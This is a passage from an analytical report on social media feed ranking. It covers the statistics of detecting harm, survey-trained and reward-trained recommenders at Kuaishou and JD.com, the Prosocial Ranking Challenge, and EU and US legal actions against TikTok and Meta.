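Looking only at people in serious trouble is of limited help in detecting harm. If scores follow a bell curve and the harmed users start out no worse than others, the share of people below a cut-off that normally catches the lowest 5% rises only to about 5.2%. Detecting that increase reliably would take well over 100,000 people in each arm of an experiment. The rise would be larger if the feed harmed mainly people who were already struggling.

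Some studies do find large differences between people, including Allcott and colleagues' study estimating compulsive use. But even the 2020 election study, with more than 15,000 Instagram users, could not firmly establish that young women gained more than others from leaving the platform.

Most studies are far smaller. If 1,600 people take part, half of them leave a platform, and a tenth belong to a group that might be vulnerable, each arm has 80 members of that group. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations 80% of the time. A study of this size would usually miss a harm as large as the average benefit of therapy (0.27), so its failure to find a difference between groups is only weak evidence that there is none.

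Positive findings also need care. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated subgroups has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect when none exists. In small samples, the effects that reach significance also tend to be exaggerated. With 500 people in each arm and a true effect of 0.06, an estimate must exceed about 0.12 to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least about twice the true effect.

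Harm to a small group of users is much easier to detect if researchers name the group in advance. Suppose a feed harms 5% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected. Detecting the harm in the overall average takes about 25,000 people per arm. Researchers who know which 5% to examine need about 1,250 per arm, or 63 per arm if they recruit only from that group. They could recruit people who volunteer that they are recovering from an eating disorder or a gambling problem, whereas a platform that tried to infer this from behaviour would be compiling a list of its most vulnerable users.

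## Live tests of feeds ranked for other goals

Most of the evidence so far concerns feeds as platforms already run them. Finding out whether another kind of feed would serve people better requires ranking real feeds differently and observing the effects. Platforms run such tests all the time but publish few of them. Outside researchers have also run them by rearranging feeds inside people's web browsers.

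### Quality scores and surveys inside platforms

Large platforms rarely rank by predicted engagement alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that most also give substantial weight to quality scores, which are the same for every viewer of a post. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has scored websites partly by how much traffic they attract on their own, and in 2021 it stopped giving political posts extra weight for predicted comments and shares. Specialists at the workshop behind the report generally believed that using many of these quality scores brings people back in the long run. In the Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier, low-quality content increased activity at first and reduced it later, which supports their view.

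Engagement and quality can look more opposed than they are when a feed selects posts using both. Suppose a feed shows only posts whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 3 then needs a quality score of at least 7, while one with an engagement score of 9 needs only 1. Among the posts people see, the more engaging ones will tend to be lower in quality, even if the two scores are unrelated across the platform. The workshop's participants knew about this selection effect and still thought the conflict was real, especially for posts about politics and health.

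Surveys are the other main alternative. A platform asks a random sample of users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Random sampling reaches users who rarely like or comment on posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but companies that send staff to a workshop on the subject are probably not typical. A commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes surveys as far from pervasive in recommendation.

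A platform can change what its ranking formula predicts without changing how it judges success. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the predictions in the formula, the measures used to decide after a short test whether to launch a new version, and the longer-term targets of teams and whole companies. A platform may therefore keep a prediction of satisfaction in its formula only because using it also raises clicks or time in the app.

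Short tests can mislead too. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. The longer test in 2020 found an average loss of 20%. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls for platforms to keep some users on the old version of a feed for at least 12 months after each change.

Even long tests may show little effect on people's lives. Ranking changes can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the effects on well-being and polarisation are usually too small for a typical experiment to detect.

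### A feed trained on questionnaires

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), from Kuaishou, is one of the few detailed published accounts of training a feed on survey answers. In Kuaishou's EASQ system, the app asks some users, "Are you satisfied with this video?", but only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it. They can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The app asks on about 0.5% of views and users respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

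In ordinary training, clicks and watch times would drown out these answers. EASQ gives them their own path through the network. The main ranker learns from behaviour, while a small add-on learns from the questionnaires, and the engineers block each from overwriting the other. A further training step then pulls the main ranker towards the answers. It takes a video $x^+$ that a user preferred in the questionnaire and a video $x^-$ that the user liked less, and reduces

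$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi(x^-)} - \log\frac{q(x^+)}{q(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the main ranker's score, $q$ is the questionnaire model's score, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the main ranker scores the satisfying video 0.6 and the other 0.5, while the questionnaire model scores them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio of the two scores is only 1.2 for the main ranker but 4 for the questionnaire model, which gives a loss of about 0.76. If the main ranker's ratio rose to 4, the loss would fall to 0.69.

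The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. EASQ therefore changes what the ranker learns from, but it does not optimise for the user's later behaviour.

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of its service.

| Change against the existing ranker | First setting | Second setting |
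|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention (LT7) | +0.04% | +0.04% |

People reported slightly more satisfaction. If these are relative changes and 600 of every 1,000 answers had been "satisfied", the new ranker would raise that to about 606 in the first setting and 603 in the second. But Li and colleagues also count watch time and time in the app as satisfaction metrics, and take the gains in both as a sign of "sustained user value". A week is too short to show that. Someone can also be satisfied with each of eighty videos and still wish they had stopped after ten, which a question about one video would not reveal.

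The questionnaire answers are also incomplete. A video that people abandon within a few seconds usually gets no rating, and the few users who respond may differ from the rest. Engagement was above average on videos that users rated as satisfying and below average on those they rated as dissatisfying. Li and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that the questionnaire works. It also helps explain why satisfaction and watch time rose together. Testing a survey-based feed would require videos that people watch to the end but dislike.

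*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by other engineers at Kuaishou, describes a method that gives more weight in training to cases where predictions of a user's behaviour conflict. For example, a video may rank near the top on predicted watch time and near the bottom on predicted likes. The method needs no extra survey data, and the engineers report that it brings the ranking closer to questionnaire answers. A platform could use surveys mainly to check a ranker in this way rather than to train it, which would also make the answers harder for the ranker to exploit.

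### When a higher reward changes nothing

Training on predicted satisfaction only helps if the predictions are accurate. OneRec's predicted reward once rose while time spent in the app barely increased, and a newer result from the online shop JD.com is similar evidence. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a product recommender with reinforcement learning, using a click-prediction model to supply the reward.

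Training on the reward alone raised the predicted click score of the top ten suggestions by 9%. But the product the customer went on to choose appeared among those ten less often, in 10.4% of cases instead of 11.0%, and the system generated more codes that matched no product. Mixing in ordinary training on past choices raised the score by 21% and kept accuracy about the same. In a live test, this mixed version produced no significant change in click-through rate or time spent.

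The reward model was trained on products the shop had already shown, so it was unreliable on others. Reordering 50 candidates by its scores moved the right product up by half a place on average. In the 12% of cases where the recommender's predictions were uncertain and the reward model clearly separated relevant products from irrelevant ones, the right product moved up by 23 places. Xu and colleagues therefore applied the reward only in such cases. In a separate live test, this version raised click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%. The two live tests ran in different weeks, so their results are not directly comparable.

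These outcomes are all forms of engagement, so the experiment did not measure well-being. But its lesson applies even more to a satisfaction reward, because a satisfaction model may have to learn from one view in 10,000, while a shop has vast numbers of clicks with which to catch a bad click model.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's ranker, but they can rearrange the posts it delivers. In their audit, Milli and colleagues asked people to rate tweets in a survey. But in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's everyday feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

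Participants installed a Chrome extension that sent the first 50 or so posts to the researchers' server each time they opened a feed. The server could reorder the posts, remove some or add others. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so both groups waited equally long. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a US presidential election, with 9,386 people in the final sample.

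The team chose two of the five rankings itself and picked the other three through a competition. Several use "bridging", or favouring content that appeals across a divide. Bridging can be based on who approves of a post or on the tone of the post itself. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, uses approval, giving visibility to posts that earn high ratings from users who have disagreed before. X's Community Notes picks fact-checking notes in a similar way. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality.

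The first two rankings in the challenge judged tone, using Google's Perspective classifiers. *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts by $B$, the average of six qualities that include compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* sorted them by

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $P$ measures divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ measures toxicity, such as insults and threats. Take a heartfelt but alarmist post with $B = 0.5$, $P = 0.6$ and $T = 0.2$, and a milder one with $B = 0.4$, $P = 0.1$ and $T = 0.1$. The first ranking puts the alarmist post on top. The second gives it 0.1 and the milder post 0.3, and reverses the order.

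*Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Each replacement needed a predicted rating of at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 from both an average Republican and an average Democrat. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, which made up at most 15% of the feed.

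The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. The researchers also used questions from the Neely index to ask about good and bad experiences on each platform, and recorded time spent. In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
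|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. The gap in warmth towards the two parties, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of roughly 40. This result alone is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a 1.5-point drop would undo two and a half years of growth.

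That comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is. The estimate is a little over two standard errors from zero, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the team had planned to test. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes, the estimate fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant, though leaving out only the heavier X users made no difference. All five rankings did move polarisation in the same direction, which supports the result.

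The evidence that reported experiences worsened is stronger, with an effect more than three standard errors from zero. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that bad news and unwelcome opinions are unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones people cared about.

Reranking had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm and rested, among other things. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. In a separate study, quitting Facebook before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. The two studies used different survey questions, but reranking desktop feeds looks unlikely to produce a benefit of that size.

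### Time spent, and the limits of a browser test

Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell, while time spent on X rose. Stray and colleagues take the X result as evidence that a platform's existing feed may be best for neither society nor business, and conclude that economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier ranking.

The published averages may not describe all five rankings, because they are almost identical to the figures for the two tone-based rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes a day for Facebook and +0.13 for X. *Diverse Approval*, the ranking closest to the original idea of bridging, cut time on X by half a minute.

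Participants spent on average about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser and 3 minutes on X, so the published effects amount to about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% more on X. These changes are not small by a platform's standards, and few companies would accept a 7% loss in exchange for a slight fall in polarisation.

The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop, and their phone feeds didn't change. The extension also left uncaptioned pictures and videos in place, so the experiment has little bearing on short-video apps. Both restrictions probably made the effects smaller than they would have been if the platform itself had changed the feeds.

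Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and were included in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the last survey in January. The early departures can't have biased the comparison, because everyone saw the ordinary ranking for at least two weeks before anything changed. Later, people dropped out at similar rates in every group. The dropouts mainly limit how widely the results apply, since those who stayed were willing to let researchers read their feeds for months, and 62% of them leaned Democratic.

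Averaging the results of five rankings made a small effect easier to detect, and the researchers had announced this analysis in advance. This analysis tests whether changes designed by experts can reduce polarisation on average. But a platform would launch only one ranking, and the estimates for single rankings are too imprecise to identify the best one. The two with the largest estimated effects had little in common, since one reduced outrage and insults and the other added news.

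Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people would adapt what they post and share less hostile material. They might also learn to write whatever the classifiers reward.

### Why other experiments found less

Earlier field experiments on feeds give a mixed picture of polarisation.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
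| Meta studies, 2020 | Chronological feed, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources, on Facebook or Instagram | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or chronological feed on X | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Polarising posts moved down on X for ten days | Down 2.1 points |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Five new rankings on three platforms | Down 1.5 points |

The third experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), also used a browser extension. Stray and colleagues think their own result suggests that such findings replicate.

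The most likely reason for the difference is that the successful experiments treated posts differently depending on their content. A chronological feed no longer promotes hostile posts, but it still shows whatever people's contacts have just posted, hostile or not. It can also remove useful parts of the ranking. The ranked feeds at Facebook and Instagram included quality scores, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the switch to chronological order in 2020 raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological users likewise saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. If dropping engagement ranking helped and dropping quality scores hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

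Cutting reshares or like-minded sources is also imprecise, because a post from a like-minded source may be hostile or friendly. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's own two feeds. Participants' political opinions and engagement changed in some respects, but their feelings about the two parties did not.

Chance and sample size could also explain the different results. A simple comparison of two groups needs more than 21,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Surveying the same people beforehand, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces the number needed, but a study can still easily miss an effect this small. The platforms and elections differed too, and nobody has tested the same new ranking on Facebook in a year without a major election.

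These outside experiments switched people between existing feeds, filtered the feeds, or reordered posts that an engagement-trained recommender had already picked. None of them retrained a reinforcement-learning system on a new reward. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the platforms' own models kept running beneath the new rankings, which did not depend on what a user did later.

Retraining a recommender for a new goal might work less well than reranking its feed. While building their rankings, Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. In a reranked feed, such a flaw would move some long-winded comments up. A system trained to maximize the classifier's score would be rewarded for filling the feed with them. Retraining might also work better, because the system could learn which conversations lead people to calmer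 ones the next day. No published experiment has tested either possibility on real users.

### Who chooses the goal

A feed designed to soften people's political feelings can be criticised as paternalistic. Participants in the challenge had agreed to let researchers make small changes to their feeds, but a platform's users would not have been asked, and many would object to a company adjusting how they feel about an election. About half of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which a committed campaigner would consider a loss. Demoting moral outrage may also favour some causes over others, for example by ranking a polite defence of an injustice above an angry protest against it.

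Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it, which is a reasonable aim but still one they chose themselves.

A stronger reply is that no ranking is neutral. When Mark Zuckerberg called the pull of borderline posts a "natural pattern", he made it sound as if the feed only reflects what people like. Moehring and colleagues object that recommenders help to create the pattern, because people shape their posts to suit whatever ranks well. Chronological order favours people who post constantly. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) add in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that avoiding harm isn't enough, since a system that must choose among thousands of harmless posts still needs some definition of a good one. Somebody therefore has to pick a goal, but these arguments don't give a company or a team of researchers the right to pick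 depolarisation.

Letting users choose gets closer to an answer. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms offer several recommenders, with at least one built for users' long-term benefit, and libraries of values already let people reorder a feed by what they care about. This works well for goals that concern only the user, but less well for polarisation, because hostility also affects its targets, and the users who would pick a bridging feed probably need it least. Most users will also keep the default, so someone must still choose it. Some choices are also hard to respect. One question raised in the 2022 paper is whether a platform that detects an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold the diet videos a user has asked for.

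The remaining option is a collective decision, in which platforms ask the people a feed affects what it should prioritise. They could do this through surveys, participatory design or citizens' panels that hear evidence before they vote. Stray and colleagues refined their own list of values with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, charities, universities and media organisations. That is a sensible way to draft a list, but those 40 are experts rather than members of the public. A citizens' panel could decide whether slightly less hostility between parties is worth slightly worse experiences online, the trade-off that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured. The decision would still apply to users who disagreed, and a platform that operates in many countries would have to choose whose panel to follow.

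The objection is much weaker against a feed that uses people's own answers about what was worth their time, because the goal then comes from the users themselves. Those answers can still be noisy, and a company can misuse them.

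## What regulators and courts have required

Governments can restrict a feed regardless of the goal its company or users would choose. The European Union has imposed general duties on platforms, which regulators enforce. In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits over harm to children and teenagers. Companies now face very large payments in both places, but no regulator or court appears to have forced a major platform to change what its recommender maximises.

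### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms of service. They must state which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, and why some matter more than others. A platform can name watch time, likes and replies without publishing a formula, so a reader may learn that replies matter but not whether one reply counts as much as one like or 27 likes.

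Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to mental well-being, minors and elections, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender. Independent auditors check their compliance every year. The company that profits from the feed therefore first judges how risky it is, and the European Commission, which enforces these duties, must show that this assessment was inadequate.

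These large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version need not be chronological. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. It also need not be the default, but users benefit little from choosing it if their choice keeps resetting. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed permanently. Meta said it would appeal.

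### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered the app's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill.

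The two signs the Commission named are sensible but indirect evidence of compulsive use. Someone may open an app forty times a day because a friend keeps sending messages. Asking users how long they had meant to stay would identify compulsive use more reliably, and TikTok could do that without further research.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. That would be about $11 billion if its 2025 turnover reached $186 billion, the most it reportedly hoped for.

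The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) makes similar findings against Meta and names the same four kinds of feature. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission considers that Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article calls the legal basis contestable and emphasises the finding's strategic and symbolic aspects.

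"Less engagement-oriented" could describe very different systems. Meta could give less weight to predicted comments, add predictions of survey answers, or replace a long-horizon recommender with one that optimizes only immediate reward. The last change would weaken the incentive to shift users' preferences but could bring back clickbait. An order that specified which harm to reduce and how to measure it would be harder to satisfy with a cosmetic change.

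In November, the Commission made a second finding about TikTok's feed, this time about the videos it selects. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. A myopic recommender could produce the same effect.

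TikTok again rejected the finding. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". Audits with automated accounts show that persistent use of "Not interested" can clear a topic from the feed, although it sometimes returns. But a teenager who is already depressed may be the user least likely to keep rejecting sad videos. Dittmer cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including videos about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

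The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision in any of these three cases. Dittmer, writing as a campaigner, blames the law's reliance on platforms' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove that a platform breached standards nobody has clearly defined. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they meet. Detailed rules would be quicker to enforce, but they would write today's guesses into law, since no experiment has measured the effect of removing infinite scroll by itself.

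### Four legal grounds in the American cases

The American cases concern the same apps and overlapping complaints, but they differ in their legal grounds and in what each plaintiff had to prove.

| Case | Legal ground | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligent design and failure to warn | $6 million in damages |
| New Mexico against Meta, before a jury | Unfair trade practices | $375 million penalty |
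| New Mexico against Meta, before a judge | Public nuisance | $567 million and new safeguards |
| States against Meta, federal court | Children's privacy, false advertising and unfair competition | Settlement of up to $17 billion |

The Los Angeles case was about injury to one person, known as Kaley. The jury found both companies negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn of the dangers (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta had appealed by July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

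The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. A company can break a law of this kind by misleading people about its product, so the verdict is weaker evidence about how feeds affect users than the size of the penalty suggests. A violation of the federal children's privacy law in the states' case is also limited evidence of those effects, because that law restricts the collection of data from children under 13. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* reports that the judge agreed with California before the trial that Meta had not obtained adequate parental consent under that law, which California did not have to prove by showing that the feed had made any child unhappy.

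Negligence and public nuisance claims do concern harm. In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people on its apps, and that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and eating disorders in young people. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He considered the features together, so he did not estimate how much of the harm came from the recommendations. The scientific evidence on teenagers is also more divided than his findings suggest.

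### Why the New Mexico judge left the algorithms alone

The judge's August order requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. Other measures include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings, hidden "like" counts, restrictions on AI chatbots and stronger age checks, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). These measures apply only to children in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing them and has said it will appeal.

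Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, although he found that they contributed to the harm. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting Meta alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

The competition argument has some merit beyond fairness to Meta. People who left Instagram in the 2020 election experiment spent all the time they saved on other apps, so a duller Instagram might mainly send teenagers to TikTok. But the same argument counts against a time limit and hidden "like" counts, which also burden Meta and not its rivals, and the judge ordered both. The reported reasoning does not explain why competition is a reason to protect the recommender but not the "like" counter.

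### The settlement with 47 states

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A federal judge approved it the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

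- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no display of the number of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

EPIC, a US privacy organisation, adds that teenagers can disable autoplay, and that parents can turn autoplay off by default or make the non-personalised feed the default. Unless parents change it, the personalised feed remains the default, and Meta can still rank it for engagement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford, who points out that the settlement also does not address infinite scroll.

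Sharma (2026), in *Two Reasons Meta's Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win for Mark Zuckerberg*, argues that the two-hour limit will make little difference except to the heaviest users. He cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which teenagers spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram and 0.3 on Facebook. But the combined average of 1.2 hours doesn't show how many teenagers exceed two. If four in five spent half an hour a day and the fifth spent four hours, the average would still be 1.2, and a strict two-hour limit would cut total use by a third, all of it among the teenagers most likely to be using the apps compulsively. New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three a day, would cut the total by only a sixth, and a teenager could use up the hours in two weeks of binges.

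Parents will probably lift many of the limits, but for a teenager, asking a parent to remove a limit is still much harder than dismissing it with a tap.

The settlement also addresses competition, the problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the remaining $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

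In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) could not find a precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promised changes weak compared with Meta's. Texas reached its own $1 billion settlement with Meta, while Florida is still suing. Individuals and school districts can also continue their claims.

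### A defective product or an editorial choice

Keller's larger objection is that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars many of the laws states have proposed, and that private settlements appear to offer a way around it. Users, including children, have no real chance to challenge such deals. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?* (Jackson, 2026) describes observers who doubt that the concessions would have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. Others welcomed the settlement as overdue accountability. Unlike Keller, Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay concludes that Meta, by asking a court to approve the terms, has admitted that the law can regulate platform design.

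The argument for treating a feed as a product starts with features that work the same way whatever people post. A notification at 2 a.m., for example, wakes a child regardless of what it says. On this view, a company that tests a design on millions of people and ignores signs of injury should be as liable as the maker of a dangerous toy. Liability also gives the company a reason to act on what it knows about harm, which outsiders rarely have the data to detect.

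The argument for treating a feed as speech is that platforms choose and order other people's words, as newspaper editors do. Meta (2025) makes this argument in its lawsuit against S.B. 976, a California law that requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor a personalised feed. Its complaint describes feeds as "edited compilation[s] of third-party expression", which the Supreme Court discussed in the 2024 case *Moody v. NetChoice*. Newspaper editors keep their First Amendment protection even when they choose stories because they sell. Defenders of platforms can add that design harms people only through content, since an infinite scroll of dull material would keep few teenagers awake.

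In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expressive, but left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Real ranking systems both apply content standards and respond to behaviour. Facebook's quality scores for websites, for example, reflect its staff's judgement about what deserves attention. Engineers who train a system on logs to maximise watch time choose the reward, but nobody decides that a particular video is worth seeing. The argument that ranking is editorial expression therefore seems weakest for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement alone. If courts drew the line there, platforms would gain protection by adding their own content standards.

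A platform that successfully argues that its feed is its own speech may lose another defence. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024, a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block her mother's claim.

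The remedy matters as much as the label, because some remedies affect speech more than others. A court can order Meta to stop sending notifications at night without affecting which posts anyone sees. A time limit is more contentious because it restricts access to lawful speech, including a teenager's own. Restricting what a company's ranker may maximise goes furthest, because changing the objective changes which posts people see. Judges may therefore have good reason to leave a feed's ranking alone even if they accept that the feed harmed someone.

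### Letting users opt out

A right to opt out avoids some of this conflict because the user, rather than the state, decides how to rank the feed. Proposals in Australia in 2026 would let people opt out of algorithmic feeds. The EU already requires the largest platforms to offer a version of this choice, and Meta's settlement gives American teenagers a similar option. California's S.B. 976 goes further for minors by requiring permission for a personalised feed.

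The effect of switching off a ranked feed depends heavily on what replaces it. Someone who uses Facebook to follow relatives can switch to the relatives' newest posts. A TikTok user who follows nobody would have an empty feed unless the app chose videos another way, such as by popularity, which also favours whatever draws the most engagement. Switching off every ranking signal would also remove the quality scores that push down untrustworthy sources. A better rule would let people refuse predictions based on their own behaviour while keeping those scores.

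Most people would keep the default feed, and an opt-out doesn't help someone who objects to a ranked feed's effects on other people, such as rewarding politicians for outrage. These are reasons to combine an opt-out with duties that apply to the default feed.

### Documenting what a system is rewarded for

Even a well-designed right to opt out assumes that people know what they are opting out of. A Reward Report, proposed by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, would help by recording what a learning system maximises, why its designers chose that goal, which failures they expect and how they will notice them. The designers update the report after release, because a system that learns from its users can change in ways that no test before launch would reveal. It therefore includes a log of changes and the conditions, set in advance, that would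 trigger a review. The worked examples include the MovieLens film recommender and a Meta chatbot.

The log for Kuaishou's OneRec could include the engineers' decision to cut the reward for content-farm videos, with the reason and the result. Kuaishou published that change in an engineering paper, but users and regulators have no running record of later changes.

| | Reward Report | Digital Services Act |
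|---|---|---|
| What the system maximises | The reward and the reasons for it | The main ranking criteria, but not necessarily the reward or weights |
| What might go wrong | Expected failures and how to detect them | A yearly risk assessment, published with confidential parts removed |
| What has changed | A continuing log | A new assessment before changes likely to have a critical effect on risk |
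| Who can check | Depends on who gets access | Auditors, regulators and approved researchers |

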